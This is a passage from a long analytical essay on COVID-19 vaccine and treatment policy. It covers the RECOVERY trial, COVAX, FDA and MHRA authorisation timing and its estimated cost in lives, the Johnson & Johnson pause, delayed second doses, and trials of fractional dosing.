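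Vaccination was good value even on the lowest of these counts. Ioannidis and colleagues found that it prevented one death for every 5,400 doses (HealthDay, 2025). At an assumed $20 a dose, that is $108,000 per life. They estimated that the people saved gained about six years on average, so a year of life cost around $18,000, not counting the cost of giving the injections. Britain's health service routinely pays more than that for a year of good health. But the benefit went overwhelmingly to older people, and the case for vaccinating healthy children and young adults was much weaker.

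### The RECOVERY trial and dexamethasone

In early 2020, doctors also had no proven drugs for people who were already ill, and many gave their patients whatever seemed promising. Most patients recover anyway, so even a useless drug appears to work most of the time. Only a large randomised trial can reliably distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford set up such a trial, called RECOVERY, and enrolled their first patient in March 2020. They designed it for overworked hospitals. Staff obtained consent with a short form, a website randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to one of several drugs, and the researchers collected little data beyond whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part and not to use unproven drugs outside trials. About 175 hospitals joined within three months.

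In June the team announced results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades to reduce inflammation. Of the 2,104 patients who got it, 22.9 percent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of the 4,321 who got usual care alone. The benefit was greatest among patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3 percent died with the drug and 41.4 percent without it. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. This fits the explanation that patients need their immune response to fight the virus early in the illness, but that an overreaction of the immune system, which a steroid calms, causes the most dangerous stage.

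A small trial would almost certainly have missed this. With 50 patients in each group, about 13 would be expected to die without the drug and 11 with it, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. Researchers need roughly 3,700 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the overall benefit. But most trials in 2020 were tiny. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA later reviewed 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials around the world and found that only about 5 percent were part of a randomised trial large enough to give a useful answer.

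The United States had far more patients than Britain but no equivalent of the RECOVERY trial in the first months. American hospitals compete with one another, keep separate records and often approve research separately. As a result, many teams started small trials of the same few drugs. The government funded some good trials, including one of 1,062 patients which found that remdesivir shortened recovery. But by August 2020 it had also let hospitals give more than 70,000 patients blood plasma from recovered donors under a programme with no untreated comparison group. RECOVERY later randomly assigned over 11,000 patients to plasma or usual care, and the death rate was 24 percent in both groups. Randomly assigning the American patients in the same way could have settled the question months earlier.

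According to Hallett, dexamethasone had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. The worldwide figure is much less certain, because nobody has good records of how many patients outside Britain received the drug. Any country could use the result, so one well-organised trial made up for a good deal of disorganisation elsewhere.

Britain did less well at developing new drugs. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one participant called the government's treatment programme slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results than the vaccine programme. People with weak immune systems suffered most from this, because vaccines often protected them poorly.

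### COVAX and the unequal supply of vaccines

International organisations led by the WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries would share the risk of backing many candidates, and donors would fund doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered less than half that number by then, and had reached 1.7 billion by September 2022.

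COVAX, the shared purchasing pool, depended on rich countries buying together, but each could do better for its citizens by signing its own contracts first. Britain joined the pool and gave £548 million for poorer countries, but obtained very few doses through it because it already had its own deals. By the time COVAX had enough money to place large orders, other buyers were ahead of it in the queue. It then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in spring 2021 when the Delta variant caused a disastrous wave there.

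Watson and colleagues reported that 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated in December 2021, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries. They estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries (about 80,000) if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of its population, and more than twice as many as they did (about 200,000 more) if each had met the WHO's target of 40 percent. These numbers are small compared with the global total mainly because low-income countries have young populations.

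Rich countries' early orders did help others indirectly by paying for factories and trials that later served everyone. By January 2022, AstraZeneca had distributed around 2.5 billion doses at cost in more than 170 countries, under terms the British government had helped arrange. Britain also donated 84.4 million surplus doses by June 2022, but by then COVAX and many recipient countries no longer wanted more. The same doses would have saved more lives a year earlier, when rich countries were vaccinating healthy young adults while 70-year-olds in poor countries were still waiting.

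### The British inquiry's verdict on hesitancy and injuries

Heather Hallett published the UK inquiry's *Module 4 Report* (2026) on vaccines and treatments on 16 April. It is much more positive than the earlier report on political decisions, whose verdict was "too little, too late". Hallett called vaccine development and the discovery of an effective treatment "two of the success stories of the pandemic". The report's reasons include decades of earlier research, the taskforces, the regulator's flexibility and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail. Starmer (2026), then prime minister, also credited a health service that could reach the whole population. Health workers gave about 132 million vaccinations across the United Kingdom in 2021.

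The inquiry did find that Britain had entered the pandemic with too little capacity to make drugs and vaccines, and that some communities were much less willing than others to be vaccinated. Tonkin (2026) reports in *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* that 96 percent of white British people aged 50 and over had received a first dose by late June 2021. Uptake was about 20 percent lower among black African people and 29 percent lower among black Caribbean people. Officials had foreseen such gaps but had not closed them. Hallett blames false information online and an older distrust of the authorities. Garden Court North Chambers, a group of barristers, notes that this distrust had left some communities more open to false claims.

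Vaccines also seriously harmed a small number of people. In early 2021 doctors recognised a sometimes fatal clotting disorder in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. In Britain it affected roughly 1 in 50,000 people under 50 after a first dose, which was too rare for the original trials to detect. British advisers recommended other vaccines for most people under 30 in April and for those under 40 in May. The mRNA vaccines can cause heart inflammation, which is usually mild and occurs mainly in young men. Hallett concluded that the system had identified safety problems quickly and that the benefits far outweighed the risks. The benefits clearly did outweigh the risks for the population as a whole, but the balance was closer for healthy young people, who were at less risk from the virus.

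The state had asked people to accept that small risk partly to protect others, but it gave poor support to those who were harmed. The British scheme pays a single sum of £120,000, and pays nothing to people whom assessors judge less than 60 percent disabled, even if their injury is lasting. Hallett heard from injured and bereaved people who felt ignored or treated as vaccine deniers, and recommended reforming the scheme and raising the minimum payment.

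## The time regulators took to authorise vaccines

Doctors noticed the clotting disorder only after millions of people had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. In the autumn of 2020, regulators had to decide how long to watch trial volunteers for such harms before authorising a vaccine. A longer wait would reveal more side effects, but more people would die of COVID-19 in the meantime.

### The two-month rule and the American election

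The FDA settled on two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half the volunteers. Moncef Slaoui of Operation Warp Speed explained that about 90 percent of harmful reactions to vaccines appear within 42 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines*. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's senior vaccine reviewers, argued that public confidence in a vaccine would depend on how rigorous such criteria were.

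President Trump had promised a vaccine by the election on 3 November, but the rule made that almost impossible because Pfizer would not meet it until the third week of November. Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told FDA head Stephen Hahn to drop the rule, according to a news report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024). On 6 October the FDA included its advice in briefing papers for a committee meeting, then issued the formal guidance hours later (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

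Pfizer also changed when it would first analyse its trial results. It had planned to do so after 32 volunteers had fallen ill, earlier than its competitors, and outside experts objected that 32 cases were too few for a vaccine that billions might take. In late October, after talks with the FDA, Pfizer decided to wait for 62 cases. Its laboratory stopped testing volunteers' samples during the talks and resumed on 4 November, the day after the US election. By then there were 94 cases. STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020) concluded that under the original plan the result would probably have come in October.

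The timing of Pfizer's trial result made some Republicans suspicious. In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee investigated a claim that Pfizer had delayed the data. A human resources employee recalled Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist who had joined her company, saying that the timing "wasn't a coincidence", according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025). In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025), Dormitzer called the idea of a plot against Trump a "false conspiracy theory". An October result could have changed the news before the election, but it would not have made the vaccine available sooner, because Pfizer still had to wait for the safety data.

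### Why Britain was ten days faster

| Date in 2020 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | | The companies start sending data to the regulator |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes the two-month rule | |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its result | |
| 13 November | | The regulator receives the first efficacy results |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies for an EUA | |
| 30 November | | Expert advisers recommend authorisation |
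| 1 December | | The regulator grants it, and announces it the next day |
| 8 December | | First injection outside a trial |
| 10 December | Advisory committee votes in favour, 17 to 4 | |
| 11 December | The FDA grants the EUA | |
| 14 December | First injection outside a trial | |

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), normally waits for a complete application and then takes about 210 days to review it. For COVID-19 it used a rolling review, in which companies send each batch of data as soon as it is ready. Its staff aimed to finish checking the laboratory work and the manufacturing before the trial results arrived, so that only the results would be left to review. This method takes more staff time, because staff may have to examine the same data several times. June Raine, then the MHRA's chief executive, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that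 the Pfizer review took 58 days. The MHRA's laboratories had started learning to test the vaccine in mid-2020, and could certify a batch on the day of authorisation.

Much of Britain's lead over the FDA came from differences in procedure. British advisers had met privately as the data came in, while the FDA scheduled its public meeting for a date almost three weeks after Pfizer applied. FDA staff also wanted time to check the company's analysis against the underlying data. When Britain authorised the vaccine, more than 19,000 of about 43,000 volunteers had two months of follow-up, close to the half that the FDA wanted, so Britain did not accept much less safety evidence. The FDA was not unusually slow, since the European Union took until 21 December to authorise the vaccine.

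### What a three-week delay cost

About 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 during the three weeks the FDA took to review Pfizer's application for emergency use authorisation. Multiplying that rate by 21 days suggests that the review led to about 42,000 deaths.

That is too high. A first dose takes about 12 days to start protecting people, and those who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for several weeks, so vaccinations in late November could have prevented few deaths before the end of December. The first American shipments also contained only about 2.9 million doses, fewer than one for every hundred people. Pfizer kept making and storing doses while it waited for authorisation, so none were lost to the delay. People who were vaccinated in March with newly made doses would have had to wait until March even if regulators had acted sooner.

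A low estimate can start with the 1.3 million residents of American nursing homes, whom even a small stockpile could have covered. Assume that without vaccines 4,000 of them would have died each week in January and early February, that three-quarters would have accepted the vaccine, and that it would have reduced their risk of death by 80 percent. Protecting them three weeks sooner would have saved

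3 × 4,000 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 7,200 lives.

For a high estimate, suppose that the whole national rollout had moved forward by three weeks. Assume the same acceptance and protection, and that 2,000 Americans a day would have died without vaccines in the weeks when most older people were gaining protection. The saving is then

21 × 2,000 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 25,200 lives.

The high estimate depends on factories having run three weeks ahead of their real schedule, which the FDA could not have achieved by authorising the vaccines sooner. The low estimate leaves out everyone who lived at home. States had used fewer than half their doses by mid-January, so an earlier start would have given them useful practice. A reasonable guess is that authorisation three weeks earlier would have saved 10,000 to 15,000 lives, and that matching Britain, which was ten days ahead, would have saved roughly half that. As a check,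 CIDRAP's *Early US vaccine efforts may have prevented 140K COVID deaths* reports an estimate that vaccines prevented about 139,000 American deaths by 9 May 2021.

Published estimates of the cost of delay are higher. Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccines at Velocity*, modelled vaccination starting 30 to 90 days earlier and found that it would have saved 53,000 to 130,000 American lives by July 2021. In proportion, three weeks would have saved about 37,000. They worked for 1Day Sooner, the group that campaigned for challenge trials, and a faster FDA decision could not have moved the start by a month unless enough doses had been ready. An essay called *This was the fastest vaccine rollout ever* simply shifts the actual vaccination curve earlier. If D is the number of deaths in a given week and V the share of people vaccinated, moving the rollout forward by i weeks saves about

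15/16 × D × (V i weeks later − V now).

The fraction comes from assuming that vaccination reduces the risk of death sixteenfold. Using it is a sensible way to allow for a gradual rollout, but the calculation also assumes that doses would have been supplied earlier, and it treats a vaccinated 25-year-old nurse and a vaccinated 85-year-old patient as equally likely to have died.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine in the United States

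Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was cheap and needed only an ordinary refrigerator, on 30 December 2020. In early January 2021, *FDA vs. Astra-Zeneca; bureaucracy vs. evolution and exponential growth*, by the economist John Cochrane (2021), quoted a complaint from Marty Makary, a surgeon who later led the FDA, that the agency was "playing games" by insisting on another trial.

The existing trials left questions open. Some volunteers had received a half dose by mistake and seemed better protected than the rest, and the combined efficacy estimate of 70 percent had a plausible range of 55 to 81 percent. The trials had also included few older people, and Germany at first limited the vaccine to people under 65. A large American trial could answer these questions, but the FDA had itself delayed it. When a British volunteer developed inflammation of the spinal cord in September,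 British advisers reviewed the case and within about a week supported restarting. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October.

AstraZeneca announced the results of its American trial in March 2021 and, after a public dispute with the trial's independent monitors over outdated figures, put efficacy at 76 percent. By then, reports of blood clots had begun, and the United States would soon have enough of the other vaccines. The FDA never formally refused the vaccine an EUA because AstraZeneca never applied for one. In April the US government promised to give up to 60 million AstraZeneca doses to other countries.

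Authorising AstraZeneca's vaccine for older Americans in January would have been defensible. They were in the most danger from the virus, many would otherwise have to wait another month or two for any vaccine, and Britain was already vaccinating people of the same age. This delay might have caused more deaths than the three weeks spent on Pfizer's vaccine, but that depends on how many doses AstraZeneca could have released that winter.

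### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. Of nearly seven million recipients, six women were known to have developed clots in the veins of the brain along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The agencies also wanted to warn doctors that heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. When they lifted the pause ten days later, they knew of 15 cases, all in women and mostly in women under 50. Three of the patients had died.

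American vaccinations peaked at more than three million a day at about the time the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use began, and then fell. Most of the evidence is against critics who blamed the pause for the fall. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* (2021) drew on surveys of nearly 19,000 people before and after the pause, and concluded that a major negative effect on attitudes was very unlikely. Both a comparison between different groups and repeat interviews with the same people supported this conclusion. The researchers thought vaccination was slowing because most of the people eager for a vaccine had already had one. The science blog Absolutely Maybe describes a comparison of countries that did and did not pause a vaccine, in which pausing reduced vaccination by less than 1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

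Other surveys found that the pause did some damage to confidence. Of 557 unvaccinated Americans in a study summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 48 percent said the pause had reduced their confidence in vaccine safety. Most also guessed that there had been at least 100 clotting cases. The sample was not nationally representative, and people who had already decided against vaccination may have used the pause to justify their decision. Demand for the paused vaccine clearly fell. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, the share of one group willing to take it dropped from 33 to 17 percent in a week, while Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines gained slightly.

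The pause therefore did little measurable harm in a country with plenty of other vaccine. It did much more harm in South Africa, which paused the same vaccine when it had very few doses of any kind. Even in the United States, officials could have taken the milder step of limiting the single-dose vaccine to people over 50 and warning doctors about heparin. Britain had set an age limit for AstraZeneca's vaccine a week earlier.

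### The invisible graveyard

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that fear of public blame makes regulators too cautious. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, their families know what happened and Congress holds hearings. More people may die when it delays a good drug, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Tabarrok describes these people as buried in an "invisible graveyard", a phrase that Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) repeats. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, makes the same point about incentives and adds that the FDA's staff are doing their best with the mandate they have. These incentives are an example of Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy, in which decision-makers gain nothing from the better outcome.

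The pandemic made delay easier to see, because newspapers printed the death count every day. In 2021 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged the FDA to speed up its work on vaccines for children. *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021) reports that Tabarrok could not recall a major medical organisation ever asking for a smaller trial before. Later that year the United States was slower than Israel to offer booster doses, and CIDRAP's *US delays, mixed messages in COVID booster rollout* reports an estimate that this delay caused about 29,000 deaths among people aged 55 and over. But fear of blame was not the only cause of the delay, because some FDA scientists doubted that boosters were necessary and wanted to save doses for poor countries.

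The economist Casey Mulligan pointed out that people who cannot get a vaccine use substitutes. Governments closed schools, and hospitals cancelled appointments, without first having to prove to a regulator that these measures were safe and effective. A fair comparison therefore sets the risks of an early vaccine against the risks of another month of restrictions.

Defenders of the FDA reply that a vaccine doesn't save people who refuse it. In a statement the FDA (2020) issued with its October guidance, Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine centre, called clear standards "critical to building public confidence". The agency had reason to worry, because the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they would take a vaccine had fallen from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, and most people feared that the government would approve one too soon. The FDA had already authorised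 hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump promoted, and had withdrawn the authorisation in June after trials found no benefit. Its experience with antibody tests had also shown that companies will sell unreliable products if nobody reviews them.

This is a good defence of the two-month rule, which the FDA set while the White House was openly pressing for speed, but a weaker one of the three weeks that followed, since the FDA then reached essentially the same decision as the MHRA. Waiting did let the FDA learn from the severe allergic reactions of two British health workers on the first day of vaccination, and its authorisation included a warning about allergies. But Britain's speed did not put people off getting vaccinated. Hallett notes that almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one dose by July 2021, and this was well above the American share. The FDA knew in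 October roughly when Pfizer's safety data would be ready and could have held its public meeting a week earlier.

Officials could also have protected the people in most danger, without lowering the standard for everyone else, through a compassionate use programme, which lets doctors give an unapproved product to patients who have no good alternative. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, wanted Pfizer and Moderna to apply for one that would cover nursing homes while the trials continued, according to an article by Brendan Borrell in *The Atlantic* that Marginal Revolution quotes. The programme never went ahead. There was a real risk that people would blame the vaccine for unrelated deaths, because several thousand nursing home residents die every week in normal times and some would have died soon after an injection. Officials could have prepared the public by publishing the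 usual number of deaths beforehand. Once Pfizer had announced its result on 9 November, the case for offering the vaccine to these residents was very strong, and a few million doses would have been enough.

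## Stretching scarce vaccine with delayed second doses and smaller doses

After regulators authorised the vaccines in the winter of 2020–21, even the best-supplied countries had far fewer doses than people who wanted one. Some scientists and economists proposed dose-sparing, which means protecting more people with the same supply. One method, First Doses First, is to give as many people as possible one dose before anyone gets a second. Another is to give fractional doses, which are smaller than the dose the regulator authorised. Britain and Canada adopted First Doses First within months, but no country used fractional doses to vaccinate its adults against COVID-19 on a national scale.

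### The arithmetic of a limited supply

Suppose a clinic has 100 doses, and that two doses prevent 95 percent of illness while one prevents 80 percent. The average number of people protected is

two doses each: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
one dose each: 100 × 0.80 = 80.

In the short run, delaying second doses gives more total protection if one dose is more than half as effective as two. Half doses also reach twice as many people, so they give more total protection if each is more than half as effective as a full dose. A delayed second dose must still be given later, ideally when factories are producing more, while a smaller dose saves vaccine permanently.

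The calculation is more complicated if protection from the first dose fades. NACI (2021), Canada's national committee of vaccine advisers, considered a pessimistic scenario in which people lost 4 percent of that protection every week. If this means 4 percent of whatever is left, protection of 80 percent falls to 49 percent after 12 weeks and 42 percent after 16. The 16-week figure is below 47.5 percent, which is half of 95 percent, but the average over the 16 weeks is 59 percent, so the delay still prevents more illness. Over six months the average is 49 percent, just above the 47.5 percent needed. NACI's modellers also found a benefit at six months.

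New variants can also change whether delaying second doses is the better policy, and the answer depends on whether a government mainly wants to prevent symptomatic illness or deaths. English researchers later estimated that one dose of Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 36 percent of symptomatic illness from the Delta variant, while two doses prevented 88 percent. At those rates, giving two people one dose each prevents less symptomatic illness than giving one of them both doses. But they put protection against hospital admission at 94 percent after one dose (with a very wide margin of error) and 96 percent after two, so spreading the doses across two people would prevent almost twice as many admissions.

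Whether to delay second doses also depends on who is next in line. On the figures above, a second dose adds 15 percentage points of protection, while a first dose gives someone else 80. The second dose saves more lives only if the recipient is more than 5.3 times (80/15) as likely to die of COVID-19 as the person still waiting. An infected 85-year-old was roughly three times as likely to die as a 75-year-old and ten times as likely as a 65-year-old. So the case for delay is very strong while people in their seventies are waiting, and much weaker once the queue reaches healthy 50-year-olds.

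### Britain's decision of 30 December 2020

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government, discussed a longer gap between doses before Britain had authorised any vaccine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave the minutes to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. On 29 November 2020, members noted that a single dose of Pfizer's vaccine seemed to work very well. The next day they looked at modelling in which a longer gap prevented more deaths if the first dose gave strong protection. They still recommended a 28-day gap.

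One reason was legal. British doctors often use vaccines off-label, meaning in a way that differs slightly from the licence, and the JCVI has long recommended such schedules. But Pfizer's vaccine had only a temporary authorisation, for two doses three weeks apart. Lim (2024), who chaired the JCVI's work on COVID-19, explains in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that this status ruled out off-label use in mass vaccination.

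Three weeks later the Alpha variant was spreading fast, and the health service could give injections faster than the vaccine arrived. On 22 December the JCVI agreed that people could wait up to 12 weeks for a second dose of either vaccine. It had direct evidence for AstraZeneca's from a trial in which volunteers had waited between 4 and 26 weeks, and those with longer gaps had responded better. It had no comparable evidence for Pfizer's, but Lim (2024), in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim*, recalls that members saw no strong reason to expect a different result, since a longer wait before a booster improves the response to many vaccines.

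When the MHRA authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December, it set a gap of 4 to 12 weeks between doses, and it changed the gap for Pfizer's to "at least" 21 days. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations announced the same day that first doses would take priority. They pointed out in a letter to doctors that for every 1,000 people who got a second dose in January, 1,000 others would miss a first dose that would in most cases have raised their protection from nothing to at least 70 percent. About 30 million people in the priority groups had not yet had any vaccine.

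### The objections from doctors, Pfizer and regulators

The British Medical Association (BMA), the main doctors' union, called the decision "unreasonable and totally unfair", according to The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination*. Clinics had to cancel appointments they had promised to frail and elderly patients. In January the BMA asked for an urgent review and warned that Britain was increasingly isolated, DW reported. It accepted some evidence for a longer gap with AstraZeneca's vaccine but said data were lacking on waiting more than 42 days with Pfizer's. One doctor raised more than £20,000 for a legal challenge, according to Management in Practice.

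Pfizer said it had no data to show that protection from one dose lasted beyond 21 days. Whitty and a deputy had telephoned the company on 29 December, and Whitty recalls that it understood the public health argument but could not endorse the change. The European Medicines Agency set a limit of 42 days. The WHO (2021) set the same limit because no one in Pfizer's trial had waited longer, and it accepted a delay only for countries in exceptional circumstances. It added that levels of neutralising antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, were modest after one dose and rose substantially after the second. UN News (2021) reported that WHO advisers set the same limit for Moderna's vaccine later in January.

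The FDA was firmer still. On 3 January 2021 Moncef Slaoui of Operation Warp Speed suggested giving people aged 18 to 55 half doses of Moderna's vaccine, according to The Independent's *FDA pushes back on ‘premature’ Operation Warp Speed suggestion*. The next day the FDA rejected half doses, longer gaps between doses and single doses as "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence". It argued that people were misreading the trials. About 98 percent of participants in Pfizer's trial and 92 percent in Moderna's had received their second dose on schedule, so researchers had followed hardly anyone for long after a single dose. The FDA also feared that people with one dose would assume they were fully protected and take risks.

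Both sides cited the same trials. Between the two injections, 39 people in Pfizer's vaccine group fell ill and 82 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 52 percent. But many of those illnesses began before the vaccine could have taken effect. Leaving out the first 14 days, NACI put the efficacy of one dose at 92 percent for both mRNA vaccines. The FDA was right that this figure covered a very short period, about a week for most of Pfizer's volunteers. It was good evidence that one dose worked, but it showed almost nothing about how long the protection would last.

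### Canada's four-month gap

Canada delayed second doses longer than Britain because it had less vaccine. It allowed a gap of up to six weeks between doses from January 2021, and on 3 March its National Advisory Committee on Immunization (NACI) recommended extending this to up to four months. By then NACI had seen results from ordinary use of the mRNA vaccines in Canada, Britain, Israel and the United States. One dose was generally 70 to 80 percent effective, for up to two months in some studies. That was lower than one dose had achieved in the trials, but still well over half the 95 percent efficacy of two doses.

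The rest of the argument for delay was the delivery schedule. Canada expected 6 million doses of mRNA vaccine in the first three months of the year, 23 million in the next three and 55 million in the three after that. With a four-month gap, it could offer a first dose to about 80 percent of people aged 16 and over by the end of June, then give second doses from the larger summer supply. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that one senior health official called the plan an experiment and pointed out that no other country was doing it. The official was right, since nobody had followed people for four months after one dose. NACI responded by tracking the vaccine's effectiveness closely and promising to change its advice if protection faded. It also suggested that provinces could keep the shorter gap for people who had agreed to vaccination on that basis. Britain had made no such exception for patients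 whose appointments were cancelled.

### What later data showed

Data from Britain soon supported the decision. Jamie Lopez Bernal and colleagues at Public Health England studied 156,930 people aged 70 and over who had taken a COVID-19 test. From four weeks after a single dose, Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 60 percent of symptomatic illness, and AstraZeneca's did at least as well. Vaccinated people who still fell ill were much less likely to need hospital care. Together, these effects made one dose about 80 percent effective against hospital admission in the age group doctors had worried about most.

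The longer gap also improved the response to the second dose of Pfizer's vaccine, as the JCVI had guessed. In a study of 503 British health workers by Rebecca Payne and colleagues, those who waited 6 to 14 weeks between doses had about twice the level of neutralising antibodies of those who waited 3 or 4. In a Birmingham study of about 170 people aged 80 and over, the peak antibody level was 3.5 times higher after a 12-week gap. Some measures of T cells, another part of the immune response, were lower. These studies tested blood samples and did not measure illness, but they remove the fear that a late second dose would be wasted.

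Lim cites two estimates of the policy's effect. One is that the 12-week gap between doses prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths and 32,000 to 72,000 hospital admissions in its first ten months. The other is that it prevented about 10,100 deaths and 58,000 admissions in England. Both rely on models of what would have happened without the longer gap, and Lim has an obvious interest in a favourable answer. But it is hard to doubt that the policy saved lives, because Britain was recording more than 1,000 deaths a day in January 2021, most of them among people waiting for a first dose.

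The Delta variant then weakened the case for delay, and in May 2021 Britain cut the gap between doses to eight weeks for people over 50. By then most older British people had already had a first dose, so there was far less to gain from making them wait for the second. Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Could Vaccine Dose Stretching Reduce COVID-19 Deaths?* that delay reduced deaths for many but not all combinations of vaccine and variant.

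Nobody has a firm estimate of how much harm the FDA's refusal did. It probably did little for the first few weeks, when American states were struggling to use the doses they had, but that changed in February. By 1 March the United States had given about 25 million second doses, while roughly half of the country's 55 million people over 65 had not had a first. Those second doses would have covered nearly all the older people still waiting. Many went instead to health workers, who were younger and in less danger.

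### Smaller doses and the yellow fever precedent

Smaller doses had been used to stretch a scarce vaccine before COVID-19. In 2016 yellow fever broke out in Angola and spread to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the world's emergency vaccine stock ran short. On the WHO's advice, health workers in Kinshasa gave more than seven million people a fifth of the normal dose. No trial had shown that a fifth of a dose prevented the disease, but antibody studies suggested that the normal dose contained far more than people needed. Researchers followed 716 people who received the smaller dose in Kinshasa, and 98 percent had protective antibodies a month after vaccination.

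Early trials suggested that Moderna's dose was also larger than necessary. In small trials, 50 or even 25 micrograms produced levels of neutralising antibodies that did not differ significantly from those produced by the 100 micrograms used in phase 3. *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared these levels with a curve that links antibodies to efficacy across several vaccines. The curve predicted that a half or quarter dose of Moderna's vaccine would be 90 to 95 percent effective, which is better than a full dose of AstraZeneca's. A third or two-thirds of a Pfizer dose was predicted to be only 70 to 85 percent effective. These predictions rest on small groups of volunteers.

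Więcek and colleagues then modelled an epidemic in a country that was vaccinating 0.25 percent of its people a day, starting with the oldest, with vaccine supply as the only limit on the pace. The table shows how much deaths fell in the model when the country switched to smaller doses of a vaccine that is 95 percent effective at full dose. The ranges cover epidemics that spread at different speeds.

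| Efficacy of the smaller dose | Fall in deaths with half doses | Fall in deaths with quarter doses |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 22 to 47 percent | 37 to 80 percent |
| 87 percent | 18 to 34 percent | 34 to 73 percent |
| 76 percent | 13 to 22 percent | 29 to 60 percent |

In this model, even a clearly less effective dose saves lives because many more people get one. The benefit is smaller for a weaker vaccine. If the full dose is 70 percent effective and the half dose 49 percent, deaths might fall by 15 percent or rise by 1 percent. The model also leaves out waning immunity, though Więcek and colleagues expected that countries could use later supplies as boosters.

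Smaller doses most help the people who would otherwise wait longest, though they may sound like second-class medicine for poor countries. If smaller doses let a country double the speed of a year-long programme, someone due to be vaccinated in two weeks gets vaccinated a week sooner, and the last person gets vaccinated six months sooner.

### Why no large trial came in time

Researchers could have tested half doses from the autumn of 2020, when the early antibody results were available. A trial that measured antibodies would have been cheap and taken a few months. The WHO's vaccine advisers called for more research in August 2021, but by November Więcek and colleagues knew of only a handful of studies, none sponsored by a vaccine manufacturer.

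Manufacturers had good reasons not to test smaller doses. If a trial succeeded, governments might draw twice as many doses from each vial and buy half as many vials. A new dose would also require new paperwork and possibly new packaging, and the company would be blamed if a smaller dose failed. Governments had more reason to fund trials, but each could wait for another country to do so and then use the results. Więcek and colleagues estimated that fractional doses could have added between 450 million and 1.55 billion doses a month to the world's supply in late 2021, but no single company or government could capture that benefit.

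The foundation of an American investment firm and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy eventually helped pay for a trial in Nigeria, according to the University of Chicago. Marginal Revolution's *Fractional Dosing Trials* (2022) announced in February that trials there had begun, but the researchers enrolled their first participant only on 21 June, about a year and a half after Slaoui's suggestion.

The results, published in *Safety and immunogenicity of fractional COVID-19 vaccine doses in Nigerian adults* (Salako, Musa and colleagues, 2025), came too late and addressed a different question. By the time of the trial, 68 percent of participants already had antibodies, mostly from infection. The researchers enrolled 1,894 people but could analyse only 540. Antibodies rose by at least two and a half times in 43 percent of those given a full dose of Pfizer's vaccine and 39 percent of those given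 half. The results for AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines were similarly close. With about 70 people in each Pfizer group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. It did not include Moderna's vaccine, which had looked the most promising.

Other evidence is favourable but indirect. *Immunogenicity, efficacy, and safety of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose fractionation*, a review of the published trials, concluded that smaller doses of mRNA and protein vaccines would probably give reasonable protection against severe illness, and that using them earlier might have saved more lives. Like Więcek and colleagues, the review used antibody levels to estimate protection. Regulators came to accept this kind of evidence for some purposes. In late 2021 the FDA authorised a half dose of Moderna's vaccine as a booster for adults and a third of Pfizer's adult dose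 for children aged 5 to 11.

### The American decision to split mpox doses

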